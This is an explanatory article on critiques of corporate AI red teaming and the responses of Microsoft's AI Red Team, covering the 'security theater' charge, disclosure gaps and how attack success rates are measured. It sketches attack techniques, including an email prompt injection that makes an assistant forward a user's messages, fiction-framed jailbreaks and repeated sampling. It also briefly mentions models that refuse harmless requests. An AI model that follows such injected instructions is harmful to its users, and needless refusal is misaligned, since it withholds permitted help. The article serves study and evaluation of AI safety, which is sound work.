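# Outside critiques of industry AI red teaming and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's responses

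## AI red teaming and Siva Kumar's team at Microsoft

AI red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by acting as an attacker or an ordinary user to find harmful or insecure behaviour. Several large developers have dedicated teams for it, and companies and governments have called it a main safeguard against the risks of generative AI. Since 2023, researchers outside the companies have objected that such testing can reassure the public without showing that a system is safe. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded and leads the Microsoft AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI models and products. He has written and spoken about many of the issues these researchers raise.

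### From war games to software

*Advocatus Diaboli*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Micah Zenko's book *Red Team*, traces red teaming to the sixteenth-century devil's advocate, who argued against making someone a saint. The colours come from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that in 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the method to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators imitate attackers against classified systems.

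Red teaming involved more than breaking in. After the intelligence failures around the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war, the US Army trained officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge the assumptions behind their own side's plans. In announcing Zenko's book, the Council on Foreign Relations (2015) described red teaming as work for "professional skeptics and saboteurs".

In computer security, red teaming is easily confused with penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a particular system. Penetration testers usually work on an agreed target with the defenders' knowledge. A red team chooses an adversary to imitate and looks for whatever route that adversary would take, which may include tricking staff. It often does this without warning the defenders.

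An audit is different again, because the auditor compares an organisation with a fixed standard and gives a verdict. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) repeat an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. A red team that finds nothing therefore hasn't certified the system, and has shown only that those testers failed to break it with the time and access they had.

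Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) found differences between AI and conventional red teams, drawing on a review of 99 papers about the former and 69 about the latter. All the AI teams in those papers had attacked an AI component, while none of the conventional teams had. But the AI teams reported no preliminary stages, such as agreeing terms with the target's owner, scanning the target and analysing its weak points. The comparison covers published research, so company teams may well do more of this preliminary work in private.

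Many well-known weaknesses of AI models also have no known fix, whereas a programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software with a small change to the code. Some specialists conclude that AI needs its own testing rules and bodies for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues disagree, arguing that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the AI or the ordinary software around it.

### The basic terms

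The model is the trained AI, and the system is the whole product built around it, including its data, tools and filters. In CSO's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), an article based on interviews with practitioners, Dane Sherrets of the security firm HackerOne compares the model to an engine and advises companies to "red team the entire car".

A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, how, to what system and with what result. For a bank's chatbot, one threat model might be that a customer types ordinary questions into the chat window and gets a stranger's account balance.

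A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A chatbot that declines to explain how to break into a neighbour's house may do so when the user asks for a scene in a crime novel. A prompt injection is an attack on the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, someone might send an email with a line in white text telling any AI assistant to forward the recipient's recent messages to another address. When the recipient asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, it forwards the messages.

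A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to score and compare models. Red teamers look for questions that nobody has thought to include. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour. They need a rate because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Sherrets told CSO that an attack may work once in a hundred tries or ninety times.

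### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, dedicated red teams usually do the testing with adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. The flaws they look for include discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

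The definition came with legal duties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models had to report their test results to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Until NIST's guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run for certain dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication, but the reporting clause did not specify how to run those tests.

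Red teaming drew scrutiny in good part because the government meant to rely on a loosely defined activity. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that the definition went well beyond security, did not require anyone to act as an attacker, and could cover many kinds of test. They cautioned against conflating these tests, since each has its own method. They also found no discussion of independent researchers, who might lack legal protection if they got a model to produce biased or abusive output. Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red teaming in the order and listed questions it left open, including which risks such tests can catch, who besides the developers should take part, and whether red teaming is enough on its own.

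President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, as the White House confirmed to Congress in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In June 2026 he signed his own order on testing new models, but it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and creates no mandatory licence, as Alabama Public Radio reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Companies that take part may face closer questions about their red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Major developers may also decline to take part, which would leave gaps.

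### Siva Kumar and the Microsoft AI Red Team

Siva Kumar came to this work from adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can fool, corrupt or steal from systems that learn from data. In the textbook example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make an image-recognition model mistake it for a different sign, even though a driver still reads it correctly. His book on such attacks is titled *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*. He also founded the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of threats to machine learning in the style of ATT&CK, which security teams use to classify ordinary intrusions. The NACD, an American association of company directors, lists him as a Partner Research Director at Microsoft.

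He is also an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, where he studies how to assess the safety of machine-learning systems and the implications for law and policy. His earlier work there includes a paper relevant to outside testers, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, from July 2020. It discusses the risk that testing the security of a live system may breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Geiger and Chopra raised a similar concern about the executive order more than three years later.

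Accounts differ on when the Microsoft team began. Susanna Ray's article *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, published by Microsoft in July 2024, gives 2018, as does the team's own paper, "Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products". CSO gives 2019. The field was very small then, and Siva Kumar told CSO that the running joke was that everyone in it would fit on a 14-foot catamaran. The team's first members were cybersecurity experts. They attacked machine-learning systems much as other security teams attacked other software, to find out whether an intruder could steal data, tamper with a system or knock it out of service.

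GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, disrupted this routine. The team's attacks on earlier systems did not work on large language models, and Siva Kumar said its main tool "broke". "We had to retool completely," he told CSO, and the team had to rethink what red teaming an AI system meant. In 2024, the team released PyRIT, an open-source tool for sending many test prompts and scoring the replies.

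While Siva Kumar's group looked for security holes, Forough Poursabzi led other Microsoft researchers in studying what the company calls responsible AI harms, meaning harmful content and its effects on people, such as hate speech or bias. Ray reports that the groups combined so that one team could examine both kinds of risk.

The team also imitates a wider range of attackers than it once did. Siva Kumar said in the CSO interview that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other advanced, persistent hackers. The team still does this, but it also plays "a teenager with a potty mouth", because curious people with time on their hands and no special training found many of the most significant jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some failures involve no attacker. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, a customer relied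 on it, and the airline was held responsible for the mistake. A team that imitated only spies and criminals could easily miss such a failure.

By mid-2024 the team had added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and its members spoke 17 languages between them. In 2026 Siva Kumar mentioned a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. These specialists can judge things that a security engineer cannot, such as whether an answer about a virus would really help someone trying to make a weapon.

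The team is separate from the people who build Microsoft's AI products and from those who measure and manage the problems it finds. According to Ray, the red team passes an issue to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which works out how much of a threat it poses, and other specialists then deal with it. Siva Kumar presents the work as open-ended, calling it "a continuous game of cat and mouse" in remarks published by the Berkman Klein Center in *An Inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025).

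### Where "security theater" comes from

The harshest charge against corporate red teaming is that it is "security theater." In *Why Vaccine Cards Are So Easily Forged*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2022) recalls coining the term in 2003. His earlier essay *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defined it as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security, such as placing National Guard troops with no bullets in their guns at American airports after the September 11 attacks. Schneier argued that frightened people want to see something done and politicians respond with something visible, while the investigation and intelligence work that does stop attacks goes on mostly out of sight.

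A security measure can be flawed without being theater. Schneier defended paper vaccine cards, which almost anyone could forge, because they served their purpose as long as most people were honest. Likewise, a red team that finds some serious faults before release has done useful work even if it misses others, provided that someone fixes the ones it finds. Red teaming becomes a problem when a company or a regulator offers it as an answer to every worry about safety. Feffer and colleagues had this use in mind when they put Schneier's phrase "security theater" in their subtitle.

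### Scope, measurement and independence

The dispute concerns three points. One is scope, which covers whether the team tests the model alone or the whole system, which version it tests, and which threat model it uses. Majumdar and colleagues complain that current practice focuses on the model and neglects the product and the people around it. Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are each secure can be vulnerable in combination, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. A good or bad result for a model therefore does not necessarily hold for a product that uses it.

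A single harmful reply shows that a model can produce one. To measure how often it will, testers have to repeat the attack under varied conditions, and even then the attack success rate depends on which attacks they chose. Feffer and colleagues want teams to decide beforehand what counts as success and how much risk is acceptable, and to ask whether anyone else could reproduce the exercise.

Independence covers who tests, who publishes the findings and who can act on them, and a red team can be independent in one of these respects but not the others. Microsoft's testers do not build the products they examine, but they work for the company that sells them. An outsider may be free to publish and still have no power to delay a release or order a repair. Majumdar and colleagues add that without a process for tracking problems and checking the fixes, red teaming becomes "merely a performative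 exercise". This would apply to inside and outside testers alike. Microsoft has since sought to involve more outsiders through its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which Siva Kumar announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026). Adding outside testers does not by itself determine who may publish the findings or who can delay a release because of them.

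## What outside reviews of published red teaming found

The most detailed outside review of company red teaming is still the one by Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They posted a first version in January 2024 and published the final version that October at a conference on AI, ethics and society. They worked from public documents and cautioned that companies may also run undisclosed tests.

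They searched for reports and news stories about recent exercises and found six: Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public contest at DEF CON. For each one, they asked who the testers were, what they attacked, which risks they considered, what resources they had and what happened afterwards. They also classified 104 research papers and read the comments that companies, campaign groups and individuals had sent to NIST after the executive order. They then held a workshop for people from industry, government and universities, where the speakers included a panellist from Microsoft Research.

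### What the six exercises disclosed

The exercises called "red teaming" varied widely in how much work they involved. Recruited crowdworkers and members of the public each spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's exercises lasted six to seven months before release.

Because crowdworkers had less time than experts, some kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, and harder attacks may have gone untried. Experts sometimes got a version of the model without its safety guardrails, but the way a company picked them could bias which risks they examined. In some cases, language models generated the attacks automatically. The software that judged the replies had learned from existing datasets and recognised only the kinds of offensive reply those datasets contained.

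OpenAI and Microsoft used early results to decide what to test next, while the other exercises had a single round. Some of Microsoft's first work on Bing Chat was called red teaming, but Feffer and colleagues thought it was closer to open-ended exploration of what the underlying model could do than to an attempt to break it.

Only three of the six exercises led to published, specific examples of harmful output, and Bing Chat's was not one of them. Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks from its work with crowdworkers, and OpenAI and DeepMind published selected examples. No one gave the full cost of an exercise. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on experts or computing. Companies have a good reason to withhold working attacks, since other people could copy them, but that reason hardly applies to costs. Without cost figures, an outside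 group cannot tell whether it could afford a similar test.

All six exercises turned up risky or harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. This is weak evidence that companies ignore their testers. A company that shelved a model after a bad test would have little reason to publish a report about it, so a search of public reports would probably miss the case. The DEF CON exercise was a public contest with no release decision to make. Developers may also have fixed some of the faults before release. The better-supported complaint is that companies often gave too little detail about their fixes for outsiders to check them.

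According to Feffer and colleagues, most of the weaknesses reported by outside researchers remained. They describe one case as a rare exception. A group of researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first telling the company.

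### Who can advise against a release

Feffer and colleagues also suggest why red teaming might never stop a release. Employees have a conflict of interest, so an internal team may never recommend a step as drastic as blocking a product. An external team may be more willing to recommend it but often can't enforce it. In the earlier version of their paper, they wrote more bluntly that internal teams would "probably never" make such a recommendation. Their argument is based on incentives, and neither version documents a case in which employees held back this advice.

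Research on AI audits gives it some support. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic papers and the work of journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. It found that only some audits led to anyone being held accountable. Internal auditors can get access before release, but they may struggle to persuade colleagues to act, and they risk retaliation or censorship. External auditors often cannot get the information they need. Even so, journalists, who work entirely from outside, had the most effect. Their investigations contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements.

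The same review describes what can go wrong when a company pays for its own audit. HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and defined its scope. Critics later accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. HireVue said it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but only after a campaign group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

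Birhane and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an audit's goal, target, scope and communication can matter much more than whether the auditors are insiders. So an outside team with a vague brief may achieve less than an inside team that identifies a specific fault and demands a specific fix. Their evidence is about AI audits in general and can't show how often companies overrule their red teams.

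### Risks that people disagree about

Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 papers by kind of risk. They call a risk "dissentive" when people may disagree about how to define it or how serious it is, as with hate speech. A "consentive" risk is one that people agree is dangerous in any context, such as a model leaking private information. They found 69 papers on dissentive risks alone, 19 on consentive risks alone, and 14 on both. The other two left the definition of harm open.

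They conclude from this that researchers have put "undue effort" into behaviour that may be acceptable in some settings. They add that attempts to prevent it have made some models so cautious that they refuse to help someone buy a can of Coke.

The count does not establish that the effort was misplaced. A small experiment and a large project each count as one paper, and a harm can be serious even if people disagree about its definition. Many researchers also ask models for bomb-making instructions because developers have trained the models to refuse, which makes the request a convenient test of the safeguards. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, yet they use the same request as an example of dissentive risk. Their other category isn't clear-cut either, since it includes writing phishing material, which security trainers do for staff drills. Feffer and colleagues accept that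 real risks lie on a spectrum.

Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, that red teaming works best when everyone can recognise a failure. Everyone would agree that a system has failed if a tester extracts someone's credit card number, but people may disagree about whether a given answer is unfair.

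In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) reports the common explanation that a hidden measure against bias added diversity terms to users' prompts, to prevent results such as chief executives who were all white men. A red team that tested only for that bias could have reported that the fix worked.

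### The public contest at DEF CON

Friedler and colleagues attended the DEF CON contest in August 2023 and published figures for it. More than 2,200 people attacked models from eight organisations in 50-minute slots. They chose from 21 challenges, each of which drew more than 1,000 submissions. Judges accepted about half the submissions as showing a real weakness. In the most popular challenge, participants succeeded more than a thousand times in getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number.

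These figures show that people could make the models fail in a short time. They don't give an attack success rate, because the total leaves out failed attempts that nobody submitted. The organisers also set the challenges in advance, which ruled out finding problems no one had anticipated. Some participants thought this meant the event wasn't red teaming.

Singh and colleagues observed this contest and two later public events, and conducted 26 interviews. They mainly object that companies invite the public in only once a system exists, when people can report its faults but have no say in what gets built. Some interviewees with experience of red teaming in other fields also felt that AI companies had borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. Military and security red teams question an organisation's plans and habits as well as its equipment. Accident researchers do the same, and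 have traced the loss of the space shuttle Challenger partly to routine practices at NASA.

At an AI company, this would mean examining how the company sets deadlines and decides which warnings to act on. That is a much larger job than sending prompts to a model, and it would be awkward for employees to do.

### How the critics reach "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues point out that governments and companies rely heavily on red teaming, even though the term can mean half an hour of prompting or half a year of expert work. No standard sets out what testers must examine or report, and outsiders often can't tell which faults the developers fixed. A company can therefore announce that it has red-teamed a model and let others assume the model is safe. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process".

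The paper's verdict is narrower than its title might suggest. It says that gestures towards red teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater". This criticism applies to red teaming as public sources define it, and the paper allows that companies may use it effectively in private. It also found that in all six exercises, testers caught harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. If developers fixed even some of those faults, the testing was not theater in Schneier's sense.

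Feffer and colleagues go further, writing that the way people publicly describe red teaming does more to calm regulators and others than to solve the problem. Their evidence supports the claim that these descriptions do little to solve the problem, since the public definitions are too loose to act on. The claim that they calm people is harder to support because the study did not measure whether anyone felt reassured. Many of the individuals who wrote to NIST were plainly still worried about generative AI, though mostly about its uses and its training data.

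Other critics point out that a red team's failure to break a system doesn't certify it. Friedler and colleagues say that red teaming cannot serve as a "seal of approval". CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, recommends treating the results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". The results may become outdated if the model or its guardrails later change.

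Even the best red teams have this limit, so it is no reason to stop testing, but it weakens any public statement that treats a completed exercise as proof of safety. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) describes developers presenting red teaming as proof of their public responsibility while the public knows very little about how they do it. Auditing has the same problem. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses "audit-washing" for audits that create an impression of accountability without supporting actual accountability.

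### What a report should contain

Feffer and colleagues propose a set of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. Before it starts, the team should decide what counts as success and how much risk is acceptable. It should also state which version of the model it will attack, what safeguards are in place and which threat model it is using, and consider what its own members might overlook. A bank testing a chatbot, for instance, would have to say whether the testers had the version that customers use, and whether a single leaked account balance would count as a failure.

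During the exercise, the team should ask whether its time, computing power, tools and access to the model match those of a real attacker, since a team can learn little in an hour about what someone could do in a month. Afterwards, it should record who may read the findings, what it has withheld and why, who must make the repairs and how anyone will check that they worked.

The authors want every public report to contain at least four things:

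- the resources that the exercise used
- whether it succeeded by criteria set in advance
- the mitigations that followed from the findings
- any other relevant evaluations of the same model or system

A company could provide all four without publishing a working attack, so the most obvious security objection would not apply. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to list any significant risks that the team knowingly left untested. They present the question bank as a starting point and leave its evaluation to future work, so they offer no evidence that teams using it find more faults or fix them sooner.

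The comments to NIST suggest that some of these proposals would meet resistance. According to Feffer and colleagues, Google argued that companies need not publish many of the vulnerabilities they find unless users need to act or an attacker has exploited the flaw and affected users. Google also wanted outside testing required or recommended only where "necessary and technologically feasible", but did not explain how to judge feasibility. Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety, by contrast, urged NIST to involve people from outside the companies.

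There was much more agreement about definitions. Google complained that people use "red-teaming" as a "catch-all", and other companies with red-teaming experience asked NIST for concrete guidance, so the charge of vagueness is more than a misunderstanding by outsiders.

CSET also suggests two ways to make results comparable. Testers could attack a model with and without its guardrails to see how much difference the guardrails make. They could also measure edit distance, which is how much one piece of text differs from another. If changing two words in an old jailbreak makes it work on a new version of a model, the new defences have probably added little. Edit distance is only a rough guide, because an attacker may need a long time to find the right two words.

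### Which complaints still held in 2025

CSET based its analysis on a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and industry. The participants agreed that AI red teaming still had no best practices, almost a year after Feffer and colleagues posted their paper. Participants, including those from industry, also wanted companies to disclose more.

Most exercises still tested a model in isolation, according to CSET. It gives the example of a criminal who uses a language model to plan a cyberattack. The danger depends on the criminal's skill, how they use the model and the network they attack. Testing the model alone may help assess the first two but can't show what would happen on the network. Feffer and colleagues' study has a related gap, since it deals mainly with tests of models. OpenAI and Mozilla had told NIST that whole systems need testing too, and panellists at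 the Carnegie Mellon workshop tended to agree.

The choice of test material can further limit what red teaming finds. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a study of how practitioners build and use sets of adversarial prompts, found that the practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. A reply that is harmless to one person may be dangerous to another, and a set of single prompts can miss harm that develops over a long conversation.

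Complaints about scope and secrecy continued in these later works. None of them repeats the comparison of the six exercises, so they can't show whether companies now publish more examples or report costs more fully. The critics are also less independent of one another than the number of publications suggests. Ranjit Singh, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Jacob Metcalf worked on both Data & Society publications, and Briana Vecchione worked on both the 2025 report and the review of AI auditing. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which produced the 2025 report with Data & Society, had helped host the DEF CON contest, one of Feffer and colleagues' six cases.

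CSET's event *What's Next for AI Red-Teaming* included Microsoft's Tori Westerhoff. In the announcement, CSET called red teaming useful but "far from a silver bullet". CSET has also considered whether legal liability would push companies to test more thoroughly, but it sees two difficulties. The harm from an AI system's output is hard to quantify, and a company could be liable for that harm and still keep its testing methods secret.

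## What Microsoft's team reported on scope and measurement

Outside reviewers could judge only what companies had published, which in Microsoft's case was mainly its work on Bing Chat. In January 2025 the company's red team published a much broader account, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), with Siva Kumar as one of its 26 authors. It reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots, Microsoft's AI assistants, 15%.

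The authors describe their own work, using five cases they chose from those operations. The paper is good evidence of how the team works and what kinds of fault it finds, but it can't show how often the team finds or misses them.

### How far the paper answers the critics

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current AI red teaming works, citing Feffer and colleagues as well as work led by Abeba Birhane and by Deborah Raji. They offer their own experience as a response to some of the concerns. Much of the paper bears on the complaints about scope and measurement, but it doesn't go through the criticisms one by one, so readers have to match the lessons to the complaints themselves.

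Some of the 2025 paper's content may also be older than the criticism. Siva Kumar gave a talk at Stanford on 18 October 2023, three months before Feffer and colleagues posted their first version. In its announcement, *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (2023), Stanford HAI promised eight lessons from a practitioner. The 2025 paper also has eight, but the announcement doesn't name its lessons, so the two lists may differ.

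In an August 2023 post, Microsoft had already explained that its testers examined both models and applications, imitated ordinary users as well as attackers, and repeated their attempts. According to the post, specialists first tested Bing Chat's underlying GPT-4 model, and the red team then tested the entire search product. Dozens of experts spent hundreds of hours on it. The open-ended exploration that Feffer and colleagues noticed fits the first stage better than the second.

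### Starting from the harm

The team describes each finding under five headings:

- the system under test
- the actor whom the testers imitate, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user
- the tactics and techniques that the actor uses
- the weakness that makes the failure possible
- the impact, meaning the harm that follows

In the earlier example of a bank's chatbot, the system is the chatbot with its connection to the account records, the actor is a customer, and the technique is asking a question. The weakness might be that the software never checks whose account the customer is asking about, and the impact is that the chatbot reveals someone else's balance.

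Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start there and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. A team that starts from a favourite attack may prove that the attack works without learning whether it matters. The authors also tell testers to consider what the model can do and where people will use it. A small model may be unable to read an encoded request, so an attack that relies on one would fail. The same model poses different risks when it helps someone write fiction than when a hospital uses it to summarise patient records.

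The same reasoning leads the team to favour simple attacks. In a 2025 column for SC Media, Siva Kumar says his team searched forums where people trade jailbreaks and found ordinary written prompts, but none of the computer-generated strings of text that many academic papers study. This is useful evidence about hobbyists, but a well-funded intelligence service is unlikely to post its methods on forums such as Reddit.

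The team largely agrees on scope with critics who want tests of whole products. About three-quarters of the products it tested were something other than a bare model. The five published cases are less varied. In four, the main weakness is in the model's training, and in the other it is in the ordinary software around the model.

The paper's last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues think no technical advance can guarantee safety, and they aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker. This view is close to Friedler and colleagues' warning against using red teaming as a seal of approval. But the paper gives no rule for deciding when a company has tested a product enough to release it.

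### The video processor and the image generator

In the case about ordinary software, the team examined an AI application that processed user-uploaded videos. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, that had a known flaw. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal resources outsiders should not reach, which could have given the attacker greater privileges within the system. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

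Testers could have sent the AI model harmful prompts for months without finding this flaw. Siva Kumar made the same point in CRN's *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable*, saying that "traditional security vulnerabilities just don't disappear". Anyone with access could also confirm the outcome by checking the version number and repeating the upload.

In the other case, the team tested a text-to-image generator by imitating an ordinary user who meant no harm. The testers wrote prompts about people without stating their gender, such as a scene with a secretary and a boss. They generated 50 images for each prompt and noted the gender of each person shown. If nearly all the bosses were men and nearly all the secretaries women, the product could reinforce a stereotype even if no single image was objectionable.

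The bias appears only in the proportions, which the paper doesn't report. It describes the method and shows a few sample images. Fifty images would have been enough for a rough estimate, with a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points either way. Readers would also need to know what proportion the team considered fair, such as an even split or the actual make-up of the occupation.

### Why the team separates red teaming from benchmarking

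Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that AI red teaming differs from safety benchmarking. A benchmark makes comparison easy, but its designers must already know which harms to test for. Red teaming takes more human effort, but it can uncover newer harms, and other people can then write tests for them. In the paper's example, the team combined a language model with speech software to see whether it could run a persuasive scam by voice.

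Siva Kumar writes in his column that red teaming tries to "push beyond measurements". Microsoft describes red teaming as the first step in the post that accompanied the paper, followed by separate work to measure and manage the risks. If so, a red team has done its job when it produces a convincing example, and someone else can work out how common the problem is. That division of labour is reasonable inside a company, but outsiders get the examples without the measurements that are supposed to follow.

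The paper acknowledges that those measurements are hard to make. Security testers can usually reproduce a software flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that when a model gives a harmful reply, testers may not know how likely it is to happen again, or why the prompt worked and therefore which other prompts would work too. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so someone has to write a detailed policy before anyone can score the reply.

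### What a clean result is worth

A hypothetical example, not taken from any of these papers, shows how much the first of these unknowns matters. Suppose a fault appears in 2% of independent tries. Each try has a 98% chance of missing it, so the chance that 50 tries all miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A team would need 149 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

Suppose a team has made 50 tries and seen no failures. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is about 5.8%, the value of p for which (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05. Even this assumes that the tries are independent and resemble the use the team cares about. Fifty rewordings of one request may all produce no failure for the same reason, in which case they show much less than 50 unrelated requests would.

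In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If 520 prompts produce no harmful replies, the result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by almost 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, which may include the most dangerous.

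Kaur says skilled red teaming can do better if the attack separates safe models from unsafe ones. If an attack works on an unsafe model 90% of the time and on a safe one 10% of the time, a single failure is nine times as likely if the model is safe. An attack that works equally often on both gives no evidence either way, however high its success rate. Kaur made up these rates as an illustration, and a real team would seldom know them. Still, the calculation gives some support to the Microsoft team's view that red teaming is more than a slow benchmark.

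### What PyRIT and human experts add

PyRIT lets a red team make hundreds of attempts without typing each one by hand. A person chooses the harm to look for and supplies some starting prompts, and the tool can use a language model to write more. It then sends the prompts to the target and scores the replies with a conventional classifier or another language model. In a longer conversation, it uses each score to choose the next message. When Microsoft announced PyRIT in February 2024, it said the team had tested one copilot with several thousand prompts in hours instead of weeks.

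Microsoft also said that PyRIT does not replace manual testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved. Language models can recognise hate speech fairly well but are less reliable at assessing specialised material, such as advice on medicine or chemical weapons. Testers need to understand a culture to know what would cause harm there. People also have to judge how a reply would feel to its reader. In one of the paper's cases, they examine how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, where a reply could make things worse without breaking an obvious rule.

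PyRIT addresses the first unknown, because repeated tries show how often a given attack works. It helps much less with deciding whose standard to use, since every automatic scorer has a standard built in. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) lists ways of aligning automated testing with expert judgement among the things the field still has to build. Bolor-Erdene Jagdagdorj worked on both that paper and "Lessons".

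### When attack success rates can be compared

The choice of evaluator can greatly change the measured attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automatic evaluators on 1,040 replies that two older Llama models had given under the same attack. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model.

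One evaluator rated the first model as more vulnerable, and another the second. A human annotator found little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. Some of the evaluators' disagreements came from clear mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs, and others came from different ideas of harm. For example, one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which two evaluators flagged as violent and two others treated as parody. The human labels came from a single person, so Wan and colleagues use them as a reference point rather than as the truth.

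Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, mostly Microsoft researchers, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They say that for a comparison to be fair, the rates must describe the same kind of thing and the tests must measure it accurately.

Their main example of failing the first condition is an earlier study that reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack got 392 tries at each request, while the established one got a single try. A request with a 1% chance of working has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

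Chouldechova and colleagues also ran their own test, using 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study. That study had reported a 31% success rate for one Llama 2 model when it sent each request once, with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied answers, and counted a success if any reply complied. The rate rose to 83%, close to the 88% that the best jailbreak had reached in the earlier study, although the two studies used different judges. Much of the apparent success of jailbreaks may come from repeated attempts.

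The second condition can fail even when everyone counts the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each actually fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge tends to miss failures in one system and report false ones in the other, the measured failure rates could be 46% and 60%. The prompts may also be poor tests. The earlier study presented ten prompts as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did.

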